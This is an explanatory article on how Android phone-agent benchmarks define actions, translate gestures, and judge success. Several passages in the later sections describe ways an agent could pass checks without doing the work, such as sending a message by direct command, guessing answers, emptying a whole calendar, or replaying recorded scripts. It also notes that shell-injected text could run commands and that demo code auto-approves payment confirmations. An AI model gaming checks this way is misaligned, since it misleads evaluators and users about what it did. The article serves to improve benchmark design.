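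Scrolling can overshoot. If the content follows the finger, one SCROLL moves a full-height page by 60% of the screen and leaves 40% of the old content visible, so the agent misses nothing. But if a fling carries the page more than another 960 pixels, some content passes by between two observations. Ten TOUCHes with no pause cover the distance in about 4 ms, which is far faster than Android's maximum fling speed. At ten steps per second, the average speed is about 530 dp per second, still ten times the minimum for a fling, but the finger also rests for 100 ms before the LIFT, which may be long enough to prevent one. The same SCROLL(DOWN) can therefore move a page by different distances on two computers, and the model cannot specify a shorter scroll.

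### Three sets of actions

By 2024 some language models could also read images, and X-LANCE gave these models a separate set of actions. The table shows how each kind of agent would search for "hide gauges".

| What the model receives | How it chooses a target | Actions for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered HTML | By element number | INPUT(2, hide gauges) |
| Screenshot with Set-of-Marks | By the number drawn on the image | TAP(13), then TYPE(hide gauges) |
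| Screenshot without marks | By coordinates | TAP at a point, then TYPE(hide gauges) |

The wrapper translates TAP, like CLICK, into three TOUCHes and a LIFT. Without marks, the model can also use SLIDE, which moves the finger across the screen and uses more TOUCHes for longer distances. The HTML and Set-of-Marks prompts also include GOBACK, which returns to the previous page, and ANSWER, which gives the user a written reply.

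The search icon is number 2 in the HTML and number 13 on the marked screenshot because the marks don't come from the UI tree. Separate software detects possible targets in the image and numbers them. A detection error could leave a button without a number, but X-LANCE inspected the output and concluded that such errors were too rare to limit the agents' performance.

The two screenshot agents need two decisions to run a search, while the text agent needs one. The extra decision matters because X-LANCE stopped every WikiHow attempt after 15 steps. But it also lets the screenshot agents see the screen again between the tap and the typing, so they can check that the search field has opened.

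### The results of 2024

The gap between text and screenshots was largest on 74 "open-world" tasks, which X-LANCE wrote to cover apps other than WikiHow. GPT-4 completed 32 of them (43.24%) by reading text. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, completed 3.04% from screenshots, equivalent to two or three tasks.

The two agents used different models and also differed in what they saw, how they named targets and how many steps they needed to enter text, so these figures don't show that text is 14 times better than images as a description of a phone. In one case, the screenshot agent, GPT-4V, saw a notice about screen pinning, a feature that locks the phone to one app, that was missing from the text agent's UI tree. GPT-4V abandoned its task and tried to unpin the screen.

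A comparison on 40 tasks comes closer to isolating the effect of the interface, because GPT-4V worked from screenshots in both conditions. It completed 10% of the tasks with marks and 3% without. The likely reason is that the model struggled to give accurate coordinates. In an example from X-LANCE without marks, it described the right next step but gave coordinates that missed the target. The direction of the result is plausible, but 10% of 40 is only four tasks and 3% is about one. If each of five successes were equally likely to fall in either condition, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time. The low score with marks is more informative. GPT-4V failed nine tasks in ten even when the harness found the coordinates, so pointing can't have been its only weakness.

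Some of GPT-4V's failures happened before any touch, because about 26% of its outputs contained no action for the wrapper to translate. As a rough estimate, if a task takes five steps, each output has an independent 26.4% chance of lacking an action, and one such output ends the attempt, the agent would get through all five steps 22% of the time. That would reduce GPT-4's 43% success rate to about 9%. Ending the attempt after one missing action is a harsh assumption, since a harness can let the agent try again, but 9% is still three times GPT-4V's score. Missing actions therefore probably explain only part of the gap between the two models.

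Text models made formatting errors too. GPT-4 failed WikiHow tasks that asked a question because it put an extra blank line between its reasoning and the ANSWER action. The harness expected the action on the line directly after the reasoning, so it rejected these replies even when they contained a readable answer. X-LANCE describes this as a significant bottleneck for the more capable models. A more tolerant parser, the code that extracts the action from the reply, would have accepted those answers and raised GPT-4's score.

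How often a model broke the format depended heavily on its training. X-LANCE compared Meta's LLaMA 2 models with AgentLM, a family that other researchers had produced by training LLaMA 2 further on agent tasks:

| Model size (parameters) | Invalid actions, LLaMA 2 | Invalid actions, AgentLM |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 81% | 15% |
| 13 billion | 34% | 13% |
| 70 billion | 30% | 3% |

Typical errors were using a nonexistent action called SHARE or writing "ANSWER:" where the format required brackets. Because of such errors, the smallest LLaMA 2 model gave the wrapper a usable action only about once in five attempts, so its success rate is weak evidence of whether it understood the app. The largest AgentLM almost always used the right format but completed 30% of the WikiHow tasks, so most of its failures had other causes.

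Nearly every model had trouble with long scrolls. WikiHow's buttons for rating an article are at the very bottom of the page. If each SCROLL moves the page by 60% of the screen, 15 steps cover nine screen heights, so an agent can't reach the bottom of a longer article unless flings carry the page further. Most agents stopped scrolling well before that, after a few steps, and clicked something else to look for a quicker route. A link to the article's references jumps almost to the bottom, but few models used it. X-LANCE then added to the prompt two worked examples that included scrolling, mainly to help with question tasks. In one test, the agent kept scrolling to look for a "Share" button that was in the "More options" menu.

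Agents also often failed to choose a swipe that no on-screen element indicated. In a separate test, X-LANCE started the same tasks either in the right app or on Android's home screen, where the agent first had to swipe up to see the full list of apps. GPT-4's success rate was 38% from inside the app and 24% from the home screen, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus fell from 15% to 9%. The numbered HTML lists the home screen's icons but contains no element for a swipe that starts on empty background.

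## 2023 to 2026: Operating-system commands, screen coordinates and shortcuts

Mobile-Env builds every tap and scroll from individual touches. Most later harnesses instead send one complete command, such as "tap at this point", and Android's own tools generate the touch events. This removes several of the timing problems described above, but the designer still has to decide how the model names a target, how text gets into a field, whether "down" refers to the finger's movement or the direction of scrolling, and how much the model may do without touching the screen.

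### Encoding a gesture

The table shows three ways to write the same upward swipe on a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels.

| Encoding | Upward swipe |
|---|---|
| Dual point (Android in the Wild) | touch (0.5, 0.8), lift (0.5, 0.2) |
| ADB command | `input swipe 540 1920 540 480 300` |
| Interpolated touches (OpenEnv) | TOUCH (0.5, 0.8), REPEAT (0.5, 0.7), …, REPEAT (0.5, 0.3), LIFT (0.5, 0.2) |

Android in the Wild is a dataset of human demonstrations that Google researchers released in 2023. Its action definitions (Hugging Face hosts an adapted copy) represent every gesture as a "dual point" action, which records where the finger lands and where it lifts. If the two points nearly coincide, the gesture is a tap; otherwise it is a swipe. This format is compact, but it omits the path and speed of a swipe, and it omits duration, so a long press looks the same as a tap.

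The ADB command also includes the duration in milliseconds, which is the last number in the table. *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* (2026), a programming guide to one of Google's models, shows that this takes little code. A click becomes `input tap` with two pixel coordinates. A long press becomes a swipe that starts and ends at the same point and lasts two seconds by default, five times Android's 400 ms threshold for a long press. The phone receives the whole gesture in one message, so a slow model or network can't turn a tap into a long press.

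The guide's code also turns drag-and-drop into a swipe that always lasts 300 ms. This works poorly in apps where the user must hold an item before dragging it, because the finger starts moving at once. The short duration also makes scrolling imprecise. A drag over 60% of the screen's height covers 1,440 pixels in that time, a speed of 1,600 dp per second at three pixels per dp. That is 32 times the minimum speed for a fling, so a list will keep moving after the finger lifts.

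OpenEnv (2025), an open-source framework for reinforcement-learning environments, returned to AndroidEnv's touch actions. The agent asks for a swipe, and the wrapper fills in the points between start and end. AndroidEnv's own encoding uses a new TOUCH for each point, but OpenEnv labels the intermediate points REPEAT, which AndroidEnv defines as repeating the previous action. If AndroidEnv applies that definition and ignores the new positions, the finger stays at the starting point until the LIFT, and Android receives a tap or a long press instead of a swipe. OpenEnv's tests check that a swipe produces at least ten primitives, but that check would pass even if the page never moved.

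### Naming the target

The AndroidArena benchmark identifies elements by their place in the UI tree. *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* describes three steps:

1. The harness compresses the UI tree. It removes layout entries and merges elements that have no function of their own into their parents, along with their text. The Clock app's alarm page shrinks from 9,633 tokens to 505.
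2. It gives each remaining element an ID, such as nd725, and the model uses this ID in its reply.
3. A lookup table converts the ID into an XPath, which is an address in the UI tree, and UIAutomator finds the element at that address and operates it.

Merging text into the parent should help with the clickable menu rows that Mobile-Env drops. An XPath can also still work after some changes to the screen. If a banner pushes the "Add alarm" button down while the model is working, an XPath based on the button's description still finds it, provided UIAutomator looks up the position when it clicks. An XPath based on order, such as "the third row of the list", is less reliable because a new row at the top makes it point to a different item.

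In *AndroidLab*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to give text and image models the same targets. Their benchmark has 138 tasks in nine apps. Text models receive a compressed UI tree and name an element by copying its bounding box. Image models receive a screenshot with Set-of-Marks labels and choose an element by its number. Unlike Mobile-Env's marks, these come from the UI tree, so both kinds of model can choose from the same elements. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 35 tasks from text and 43 from marked screenshots. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better from text, completing 26 tasks compared with 23 from marked screenshots.

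By 2026, many models could give coordinates directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash places its targets on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, and the harness converts them to pixels:

x = X / 1000 × W, y = Y / 1000 × H,

where (X, Y) is the model's answer and W and H are the screen's width and height. The centre of the "Add alarm" button, at (540, 2112), is (500, 880) on the grid. One grid step is about 1 pixel wide and 2.4 pixels high, so the grid costs almost no precision. The guide points out that the same output would also work on an iPhone, because only the code that carries out the touches would have to change.

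However, different models use different scales. In *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two models in the same agent, Qwen3.5-plus with coordinates from 0 to 1000 and Kimi-k2.5 with coordinates from 0 to 1. The next table shows where a touch meant for the "Add alarm" button would land if the harness assumed the wrong scale.

| Model's answer | Scale the harness assumes | Where the touch lands |
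|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.88) | 0 to 1000 | (0, 2), the top left corner |
| (500, 880) | 0 to 1, with larger values cut to 1 | the bottom right corner |
| (500, 880) | pixels | (500, 880), in the upper half of the screen |
| (540, 2112) | 0 to 1000 | (583, 5068), far below the screen |

OpenEnv moves out-of-range coordinates to the nearest screen edge, so a model using the wrong scale would get no error message. It would keep tapping the corner, and the benchmark would record the scale error as poor aim. A range check would catch numbers that are too large, but it would miss a wrong-scale answer such as (500, 880), which is also a valid pixel position. A better precaution is to ask each new model to tap a few known buttons before the benchmark starts.

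The order of the coordinates can cause the same trouble. Gemini's actions list y before x, whereas the agent that Zheng and colleagues used uses [x, y]. Gemini labels each number, so the order doesn't matter if the harness reads the labels. A harness that relied only on the order would turn (500, 880) into (880, 500) and tap near the right edge, halfway down the screen.

### Entering text

Mobile-Env's INPUT action taps an element, types and presses Enter, but other harnesses divide these steps differently. In Android in the Wild, the type action only sends text, without selecting a field or pressing Enter. *AndroidWorld* describes typing into a field that already has the cursor, and lists Enter as a separate action. AndroidArena's set-text action includes the field's ID, so the model doesn't need to tap the field first, but Enter is again separate. Gemini's type action has an option to press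 Enter afterwards, which is off by default.

Making Enter a separate action prevents the accidental submissions that Mobile-Env's automatic Enter can cause, but it also adds a decision to every search. If the model omits Enter, the agent may wait for the results of a search it never ran.

Few of these action sets specify what happens to text already in the field. Two newer tools for controlling phones offer an explicit choice. Midscene's *API reference (Android)* lists modes for replacing the old text, adding to it and clearing the field. Mobilerun's *adb tools* describes an option that clears the field first where possible. The Gemini guide's code has no such option, so a model that misspells a search has to delete the text another way, such as with one key press per character.

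Some characters are also hard to type. Android's text command uses %s to mean a space. According to Mobilerun, ADB alone can type only printable ASCII (basic English letters, digits and punctuation), so in that mode Mobilerun's software rejects all other characters, as well as any text that contains a literal %s. To type Chinese or emoji, it installs a special keyboard app on the phone. Xu and colleagues' annotators also used a keyboard app, ADB Keyboard, for both Chinese and English. OpenEnv sends Chinese characters and emoji through the plain ADB command, but according to OpenEnv, some special characters may fail on some versions of Android.

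Even English text can fail, because an ADB shell command passes through the phone's command shell, where apostrophes, ampersands and semicolons have special meanings. OpenEnv escapes these characters, marking them as ordinary text. The Gemini guide's code replaces only spaces, so a message containing "don't" could produce an error, and text after a semicolon could run as a separate command. The risk is greater when an agent copies text from a web page or a message, because someone else may have written it.

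### Scrolling down and swiping down

"Scroll down" normally means moving to content further down the page, which on a touchscreen requires moving the finger up. "Swipe down" describes the finger's movement, so it brings back content from higher up the page. OpenEnv's list of actions defines scroll_down as a swipe up, but its code example labels an upward finger movement, from 70% to 30% of the screen's height, as "Swipe down (scroll)".

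Programmers also ran into this confusion when no language model was involved. In *flingGesture directions are the wrong way round*, a forum thread about the app-testing tool Appium, a tester complains that requesting a "down" fling moves the finger up. The reply points to code copied from UIAutomator, which deliberately swipes in the opposite direction to the one requested.

The description in the prompt may be a language model's only clue to what an action does. AndroidArena's prompt describes the swipe-up action as "Scroll up the screen", although swiping up ordinarily scrolls down. Zheng and colleagues' prompt instead includes the rule that scrolling moves the content and swiping is a system gesture.

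The Gemini guide contains a riskier mismatch. Its prompt tells the model to scroll down before assuming an element is missing. Scrolling isn't among the ten actions listed for phones, so the model would normally have to use drag-and-drop. But the code does include a scroll function, and its "down" moves the finger down, which scrolls the page up. If the model called it with "down" at the top of a page, the page would not move, or perhaps would refresh, and the model could wrongly conclude that the element didn't exist. Drag-and-drop avoids this ambiguity because the model has to give both end points.

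### Shortcuts

Some actions replace a series of touches. AndroidWorld, whose paper describes its actions in an appendix, offers the following:

| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Touch the screen | click, long press, scroll in four directions |
| Enter text | input text, press Enter |
| Move around the phone | home, back, open an app by name |
| Handle timing and errors | wait, unknown (does nothing, for internal errors) |
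| Report to the user or harness | answer, status (in progress, complete or infeasible) |

The model can click by giving either an element's number or a pair of coordinates. Home and back are key presses, so the model doesn't have to find a button or perform a navigation gesture.

Opening an app by name has a larger effect, because finding the icon can be a task in itself. In X-LANCE's tests, GPT-4 did markedly worse when it had to start from the home screen. In preliminary tests for AndroidLab, Xu and colleagues found that agents failed because they couldn't launch the right app, even when the instruction named it. They therefore started every task inside the app, so AndroidLab's scores don't measure whether agents can open the right one.

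A model may still have to find an app's identifier before it can use an action called open_app. Although the Gemini guide describes the action as opening an app by name, the code requires the package name, Android's internal identifier for the app. The model can request a list of installed packages, but the list includes only third-party apps, not preinstalled ones such as Settings. It is sometimes unclear which shortcuts an agent had. A table in the paper by Zheng and colleagues lists open_app as available only in AndroidWorld, but the paper's description of the prompt says the AndroidWorld version omits it.

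Either the harness or the model can wait for the screen to update after an action. AndroidLab waits three seconds after every operation. AndroidWorld can check that the elements on the screen have stopped changing before it captures them, and it also gives the model a wait action. The Gemini guide's code takes a screenshot immediately after each action, so the model has to detect that a page is still loading. This is difficult when a slow update looks just like a failed tap. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which an agent managing bookmarks kept repeating a removal because the screen had not yet changed.

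The most powerful shortcuts bypass the screen. AndroidWorld includes functions for sending text messages, opening web pages and managing contacts, which its designers intended for future research on agents that combine touches with direct commands. One of its tasks is to send a message with the Simple SMS Messenger app. An agent could send the message with one call to send_text_message, without opening the app. The check for this task searches the phone's database for the message, so it might count the attempt as a success even though the agent didn't use the app as instructed.

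*Mobile-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lets its agent click, scroll, enter text and call 103 functions, or APIs, that apps and Android make available to other programs. Setting an alarm for 7:30 takes four steps on the screen but only one with an API. Another call opens a map app with the route to Shanghai already filled in. Midscene lets the agent run any ADB shell command, which could change settings or delete files with no visible touch.

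Gemini 3.5 Flash can flag an action for the user to confirm, for example before a payment. The guide's demonstration code carries out every flagged action first and then automatically approves the request. The guide tells programmers to ask the user first in a real product.

### The same search in three harnesses

Hugging Face hosts a recorded demonstration from AndroidControl, another dataset of people using phones. The goal is to play "Casta diva" in Dailymotion, a video app. The person opens the app, taps at (405, 2271) and then at (540, 243), and enters "Casta diva by Maria Callas". The table shows these steps translated for three harnesses, with the Enter key added to start the search. The translations depend on four assumptions: the first tap opens the search page, the second selects the text field, the screen measures 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, and AndroidArena's list of apps includes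 Dailymotion.

| Step | AndroidArena | Gemini guide | OpenEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the app | start [Dailymotion] | open_app(package name) | swipe up to the list of apps, tap the icon |
| Open the search page | click [ID of the search button] | click(y=946, x=375) | tap (0.375, 0.946) |
| Select the field | part of the next action | click(y=101, x=500) | tap (0.5, 0.101) |
| Enter the text | set-text [ID of the field] [text] | type(text, press_enter=true) | type_text(text) |
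| Start the search | press-enter | part of the previous action | press_button(ENTER) |
| **Actions** | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Points to locate** | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| **Decisions** | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The last row counts one decision for each type of action and one for each thing the model must specify, such as an app, an element, a point or text. Pressing Enter always counts as one decision. OpenEnv's total is higher mainly because it has no action for opening an app.

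The kind of decision a model has to make matters as much as the number of decisions. If a model hits its target 95% of the time, two taps in a row succeed about 90% of the time and three about 86%. The start and end points of OpenEnv's swipe need much less accuracy than a tap. AndroidArena's model never has to aim, but it depends on the UI tree giving the search button a recognisable description. If the swipe fault described above occurs in OpenEnv, the agent would be unable to reach the list of apps.

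### How much the model should have to do

High-level actions suit language models, which are good at choosing from written options but slow to respond. They also help researchers study planning, because a failure is less likely to come from tapping the wrong spot. They save steps too, which matters when a benchmark limits how many the agent can take.

Deng and colleagues measured the combined effect by running GPT-4 with and without API calls:

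| Type of task | Pass rate with APIs | Pass rate without | Average steps with APIs | Average steps without | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One app, one task | 81.0% | 74.4% | 3.8 | 6.1 | 10 |
| One app, several tasks | 63.0% | 48.0% | 13.9 | 16.9 | 20 |
| Several apps | 26.5% | 9.5% | 44.9 | 49.2 | 50 |

The same model did better with APIs on every type of task. In the tests with several apps, it passed 53 of 200 tasks with APIs and 19 without. Deng and colleagues say the failures happened because agents scrolled inaccurately, explored pages inefficiently and couldn't click buttons that had only a picture. The step limit probably contributed too. Without APIs, the average attempt at a multi-app task used 49 of the 50 steps allowed, so some agents may have run out of steps on tasks they could have finished.

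The choice of tasks favours the APIs, however. Deng and colleagues deliberately included many tasks in which API calls are useful. APIs are combined with touches in 85% of the single-app tasks and all of the multi-app tasks. GPT-4 judged whether each attempt had passed, and the researchers found that it sometimes gave weaker models credit after they stopped too early. Their other measure, which counts how many expected steps the agent carried out, is even less suitable for this comparison because about 29% of those steps are API calls, which an agent without APIs can't make however well it does the task.

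Xu and colleagues trained two copies of CogVLM2, an open image model, on the same demonstrations, changing only how the model identified its target. One copy learned to pick numbered marks, and the other learned to give an element's bounding box on an unmarked screenshot. The copy with marks completed 16 of the 138 tasks and the other completed 8. That difference could be partly luck, but the screen also changed after 86% of the actions with marks and only 55% of those with boxes, as one would expect if many of the box-based actions missed their targets. CogVLM2 is an older model, and the gap may be much smaller for models trained to give coordinates, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

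Neither experiment varies how the harness performs a gesture, so the effect on language models of replacing raw touches with a complete ADB command is still only an inference from their response times. DeepMind's 2022 experiments did show a large benefit from ready-made gestures for reinforcement-learning agents.

One argument for low-level actions is that they can work in apps that high-level actions can't reach. An API call works only if the app's developers provide the function, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs substantial support from app companies. They also found that language models tend to make up details when calling APIs. Targeting screen elements can fail too. Xu and colleagues report that the usual ADB method for reading the UI tree waits for the screen to become still and gives up if this takes too long, so it may fail on a music player with a moving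 progress bar. Their data collection tool reads the tree through Android's accessibility service instead, but a model that works from screenshots doesn't need the tree.

Low-level actions also test abilities that the shortcuts don't. The AndroidWorld paper lists carousels, long presses and multi-finger zooming as reasons phones are harder to operate than desktop computers, but the actions it describes include no free drag or multi-finger gestures. Its phone version of a set of small web tasks leaves out two dragging tasks because the drag scrolled the page and moved the task out of view. A high score on AndroidWorld is therefore no evidence that an agent can rearrange items by dragging them or zoom in on a map with two fingers.

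## 2024: Judging success by the state of the phone

After a harness carries out an agent's actions, it has to decide whether the agent completed the task. Mobile-Env, AndroidWorld and AndroidLab check the result, whereas another method compares the actions with a recorded human demonstration.

### Comparing actions with a demonstration

Suppose the task is to turn on airplane mode, and the person who recorded the demonstration opened Settings, found the network page and tapped the switch. An agent that instead swipes down from the top of the screen and taps the airplane icon gets the same result, but a harness that compares the two sequences step by step gives it a score of zero because they have no actions in common.

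Alternative routes are common. *MobiBench* (2025), a benchmark that accepts several routes, reports an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step. At that rate, an agent that picked at random among the valid actions would match a six-step demonstration only about once in 660 attempts, even though it never made a mistake. Real agents tend to choose the same obvious steps as people, so the actual error is smaller, but it always lowers the agent's score. *AndroidWorld* also notes that apps don't always respond the same way twice, and that an agent may take a wrong step and then correct it.

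AndroidArena uses a more forgiving kind of matching. Its annotators recorded the shortest sequence they could find for each task. The harness then looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* gives this example, in which each letter is an action:

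```
demonstration:  A B C D E F G
agent:          A X Y B U V W E F F F G Z
```

Step-by-step comparison would credit only the first action, A. The longest common subsequence is A, B, E, F, G. AndroidArena calculates three scores from it, where L is the length of the demonstration:

- The completion ratio is k / L, where k is the position in the demonstration of the last matched action. Here it is 7/7, or 1.
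- The reversed redundancy ratio is L divided by the number of actions the agent took. Here it is 7/13, or 0.54.
- The task reward adds γ^(L−i) for each matched action i, with γ between 0 and 1, so later actions count for more. Here it is γ⁶ + γ⁵ + γ² + γ + 1.

The paper gives two reasons for this method. A plain pass or fail doesn't show how far an agent got, and step-by-step matching penalizes harmless exploration. Both are good reasons to prefer this method to step-by-step matching, but it still judges agents against the demonstration. In the airplane-mode example, the common subsequence is empty. The method can also overrate an agent. The agent above has a completion ratio of 1 although it never performed C or D. If D was choosing the recipient of a message and G was pressing Send, the message may have gone to the wrong person.

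For its success rate, AndroidArena has GPT-4 separately judge each attempt from the record of actions and screens. The success rate correlates with the task reward at 0.87 and with the completion ratio at 0.91, which AndroidArena takes as support for using GPT-4 as a judge. These correlations show that the measures broadly agree, but any of them could still be wrong about a particular attempt. For example, all three could reward an agent that went through the expected steps but failed to save.

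### Mobile-Env: checking during the attempt

X-LANCE built Mobile-Env to watch for signs of success while the agent works. The harness can search for text or icons in the screenshot, for an element in the UI tree, for a line in Android's system log, or for a particular answer from the agent. A task designer combines these signals in three ways:

- **AND:** an email is ready to send only if both the recipient and the contents are correct.
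- **OR:** either the Quick Settings menu or the Settings app can show that airplane mode is on.
- **Order:** the item must be in the shopping basket before the agent places the order.

In one of X-LANCE's tasks, the user wants the morning alarm switched off if the forecast for the next day is rain, and left on if it is dry. The agent must look at the forecast before it deals with the alarm. In simplified form, the condition for success is:

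```
(forecast shows rain,     THEN  morning alarm is off)
OR
(forecast shows no rain,  THEN  morning alarm is on)
```

If rain is coming, the agent succeeds by opening the weather app, which produces the first signal, and then opening the clock and switching off the alarm, which produces the second. An agent that switches off the alarm without checking the forecast fails, even if it rains.

The dry case is harder to judge because the alarm is already on, so the correct final state is the same as the starting state. Only the order constraint distinguishes an agent that checked the forecast from one that did nothing. If the harness reads the alarm's state from the screen, it may also never detect the alarm, because an agent that reads the forecast and correctly leaves the alarm on may not open the clock. The designer would have to require a visit to the clock or accept the agent's report that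 it has finished.

Checking during the attempt also lets the harness reward partial progress and give instructions in stages. The WikiHow tasks have 2.68 stages on average, such as finding an article and then sharing it. X-LANCE adds that a check made afterwards may have to save a file or close an app first, which can change the state being tested. However, a harness can miss something that appears only briefly. Mobile-Env captures the UI tree slowly, so a confirmation message could appear and disappear between two captures.

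### AndroidWorld: checking afterwards

AndroidWorld mostly checks the phone after the agent has stopped. Through ADB, the harness can read files, app databases and system settings, often in the same form in which the apps store them. AndroidEnv's rewards could require programmers to add log messages to an app's source code, but AndroidWorld's checks work on unmodified apps. The paper's task list classifies its 116 tasks as follows:

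| What the harness checks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| An app's database | 50 |
| Files | 24 |
| A piece of text, usually the agent's answer | 20 |
| System settings and similar information from Android | 14 |
| Elements on the screen | 7 |
| A file and a database together | 1 |

The paper includes simplified code for a task that asks the agent to send a text message:

1. The harness generates a random phone number and message and puts them into the instruction.
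2. It empties the phone's message database, so an old message can't count as a success.
3. The agent works until it stops or uses up its 12 steps.
4. The harness reads the database and looks for a message with the right number and text.
5. It empties the database again for the next task.

The check doesn't depend on how the messaging app looks, so a redesigned screen wouldn't break it. Several tasks can also use the same function. In one task, the agent must write a note and send its contents by text message, and the harness awards half a point for the file and half for the message.

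Deletion tasks need more careful checks. When the task is to delete the events on a certain day, AndroidWorld also adds unrelated "noise" events to the calendar. The simplified code for this task checks only that the target events are gone, so an agent could pass by emptying the whole calendar. A complete check must also confirm that the noise events are still there. Similarly, the benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) requires agents to leave distractor files intact in its photo tasks.

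### AndroidLab: sub-goals on the screen

Xu and colleagues objected to action matching because it restricts the agent's route, and to reliance on device state because it restricts the choice of tasks. For most of AndroidLab's 93 operation tasks, they specified a series of sub-goals, each a page with particular elements in its UI tree. The agent succeeds if it reaches all of them. The harness must record each sub-goal when the agent reaches it, because the last page may not show what the agent entered earlier.

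Checking sub-goals gives credit for partial progress without prescribing every tap, but an agent that reached the right result without passing through the expected page would still fail. In the other 45 tasks, the agent answers a question, and a language model compares its reply with a prepared answer. This avoids failing a correct reply for its wording, but makes the result depend on another model's judgement.

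### Making runs repeatable

A fair comparison also requires every agent to start from the same conditions. AndroidWorld uses an emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 and resets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 before each task, so "this Friday" always means the same date. Most apps are fixed versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps. All the apps work without a login and can store their data on the phone. AndroidLab also fixes the time and location, and its apps work offline with stored records.

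Mobile-Env's stored copy of WikiHow took more work because the app normally loads its content from the internet. X-LANCE downloaded 107,448 pages, with 856,045 resources in all (about 88 GiB), and built a server that replays them to the app. Many apps refuse to connect to such a server because they accept only certain security certificates, a protection called certificate pinning. X-LANCE found three ways around this: adding the server's certificate to the Android system image, replacing the app's certificate check while it runs, or repackaging the app without the restriction. At least one of these methods worked for most of the apps X-LANCE tried.

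Search was harder, because nobody can download the results for every possible query. X-LANCE built its own search engine for the article titles and displayed the results in a copy of WikiHow's results page. Every agent therefore gets the same results for the same search, though they may differ from the real WikiHow's.

Fixed conditions create a new weakness. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded successful attempts by a leading model and replayed the actions with a script that never looked at the screen. On MobileWorld, an Android benchmark with longer tasks, the script completed 41.5% of the tasks and the model itself 32.7%. The arithmetic explains why. If a model completes a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

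1 − (1 − p)^k.

The script needs only one success, provided the phone starts in the same state and responds in the same way. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, it should complete the task 83% of the time. On DigiWorld, the team's own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script had a success rate of 6.9%, compared with 45.7% for the model.

AndroidWorld's random parameters offer some protection against recorded scripts. A script recorded for one text message would type the wrong number the next time, though a script for a task without parameters, such as "Take one photo", might still succeed. Researchers can give every agent the same tasks by reusing the seed, a number that controls the random choices.

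The choice of seed affects the score. The same GPT-4 Turbo agent completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks with three different seeds, a spread of about eight tasks. In one expense task, the agent could select a category that was already visible, such as "Housing", but consistently failed when the seed required "Food", which it had to scroll sideways to find. A test with only one seed could therefore overstate or understate this agent's ability to enter expenses.

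The same benchmark can give different results on different installations. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports results for the 116 tasks on an ordinary emulator and in Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. The model Qwen3-VL-8B completed 56 tasks on the emulator and 63 in Docker, a difference that could be chance. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B completed 56 on the emulator and 27 in Docker, a gap much too large to dismiss as chance. These results show that a fixed phone image and date aren't enough to guarantee a repeatable score, though the cause of the gap isn't clear from them.

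### What a state check can miss

A check detects only the changes its designer anticipated. In the text-message example, an agent that sent the right message to the right person and also to three strangers would pass, because the code checks only for the correct message. Comparing the phone's whole state before and after would catch this, but the comparison is harder on an Android phone, which also changes many files by itself, than on a simulated replica such as MobileGym, which *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes as a browser-hosted platform with state-based evaluation.

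The final state also shows little about efficiency, since a saved alarm looks the same after five steps or fifty. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) makes the related criticism that final success doesn't show how reliably an agent worked. AndroidLab compares the length of an agent's path with a human's and reports how many of the agent's actions changed the screen. AndroidWorld limits the number of steps, usually to about twice what a person needed. This limit can greatly affect the success rate. In the tests reported in *ScopeAct* (2026), one agent's rate was 91.4% with an extended allowance and 62.9% within the official limit.

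An agent can also pass a task without doing the work. One AndroidWorld task asks whether a note is marked as a to-do item and requires the answer "True" or "False", so a guess has an even chance of being right if both answers are equally common. An agent asked to send a message through a messaging app could instead send it with a direct command, as described earlier.

Some tasks don't change the state of the phone, so the final state can't show whether the agent did them. If the user asks the agent to confirm that Wi-Fi is on, and it is, the phone should end in the same state it started in. *ProBench* (2025) therefore adds tasks that the harness judges by what happened during the run. Other researchers give the screenshots to a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, and ask it to judge whether the agent succeeded.

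### Which apps researchers can test

The harness can check an app's database only if it can read it, which rules out many of the apps people use most. A bank or a delivery company keeps the important records on its own servers. Even when the data is on the phone, Android normally prevents other programs from reading it. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes running AndroidWorld on cloud emulators without root access, the administrator rights that lift this restriction. The team had to re-sign apps with its own key to work around this. Ten tasks still needed the standard emulator. The text-message tasks required its simulated modem, two camera tasks required root access to reset the app, and one contacts check relied on text that the cloud version couldn't supply.

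AndroidWorld's paper acknowledges that it covers only open-source and built-in apps. The paper argues that open-source apps are often harder to operate, because popular commercial apps have more polished screens and more shortcuts. The restriction therefore doesn't necessarily make the benchmark easier, but the tasks also leave out logins, payments and content that changes from day to day.

Checking for success through signals from the screen lets a benchmark use more apps. X-LANCE could include the food-delivery app Ele.me and the film site IMDb without access to their databases. But those tasks ran on the live internet, so a later agent might see different restaurants or a different page layout. Another option is to build substitutes, as OS-Omni does. Its harness reads the state of its own shopping app and can use evidence from a local mail service.

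### Faulty tasks and faulty checks

The checks are software, so they can have bugs. AndroidWorld's designers asked six volunteers with programming experience to look for bugs as they rated the tasks, and fixed more than 30 before release. ScopeAct later identified five more kinds of task in which the official check rejects valid results. Correcting these checks changed between 0 and 12 of each agent's 348 outcomes, or up to 3.4 percentage points. An error of that size could reverse the order of two closely ranked agents, but not of two agents whose scores are far apart.

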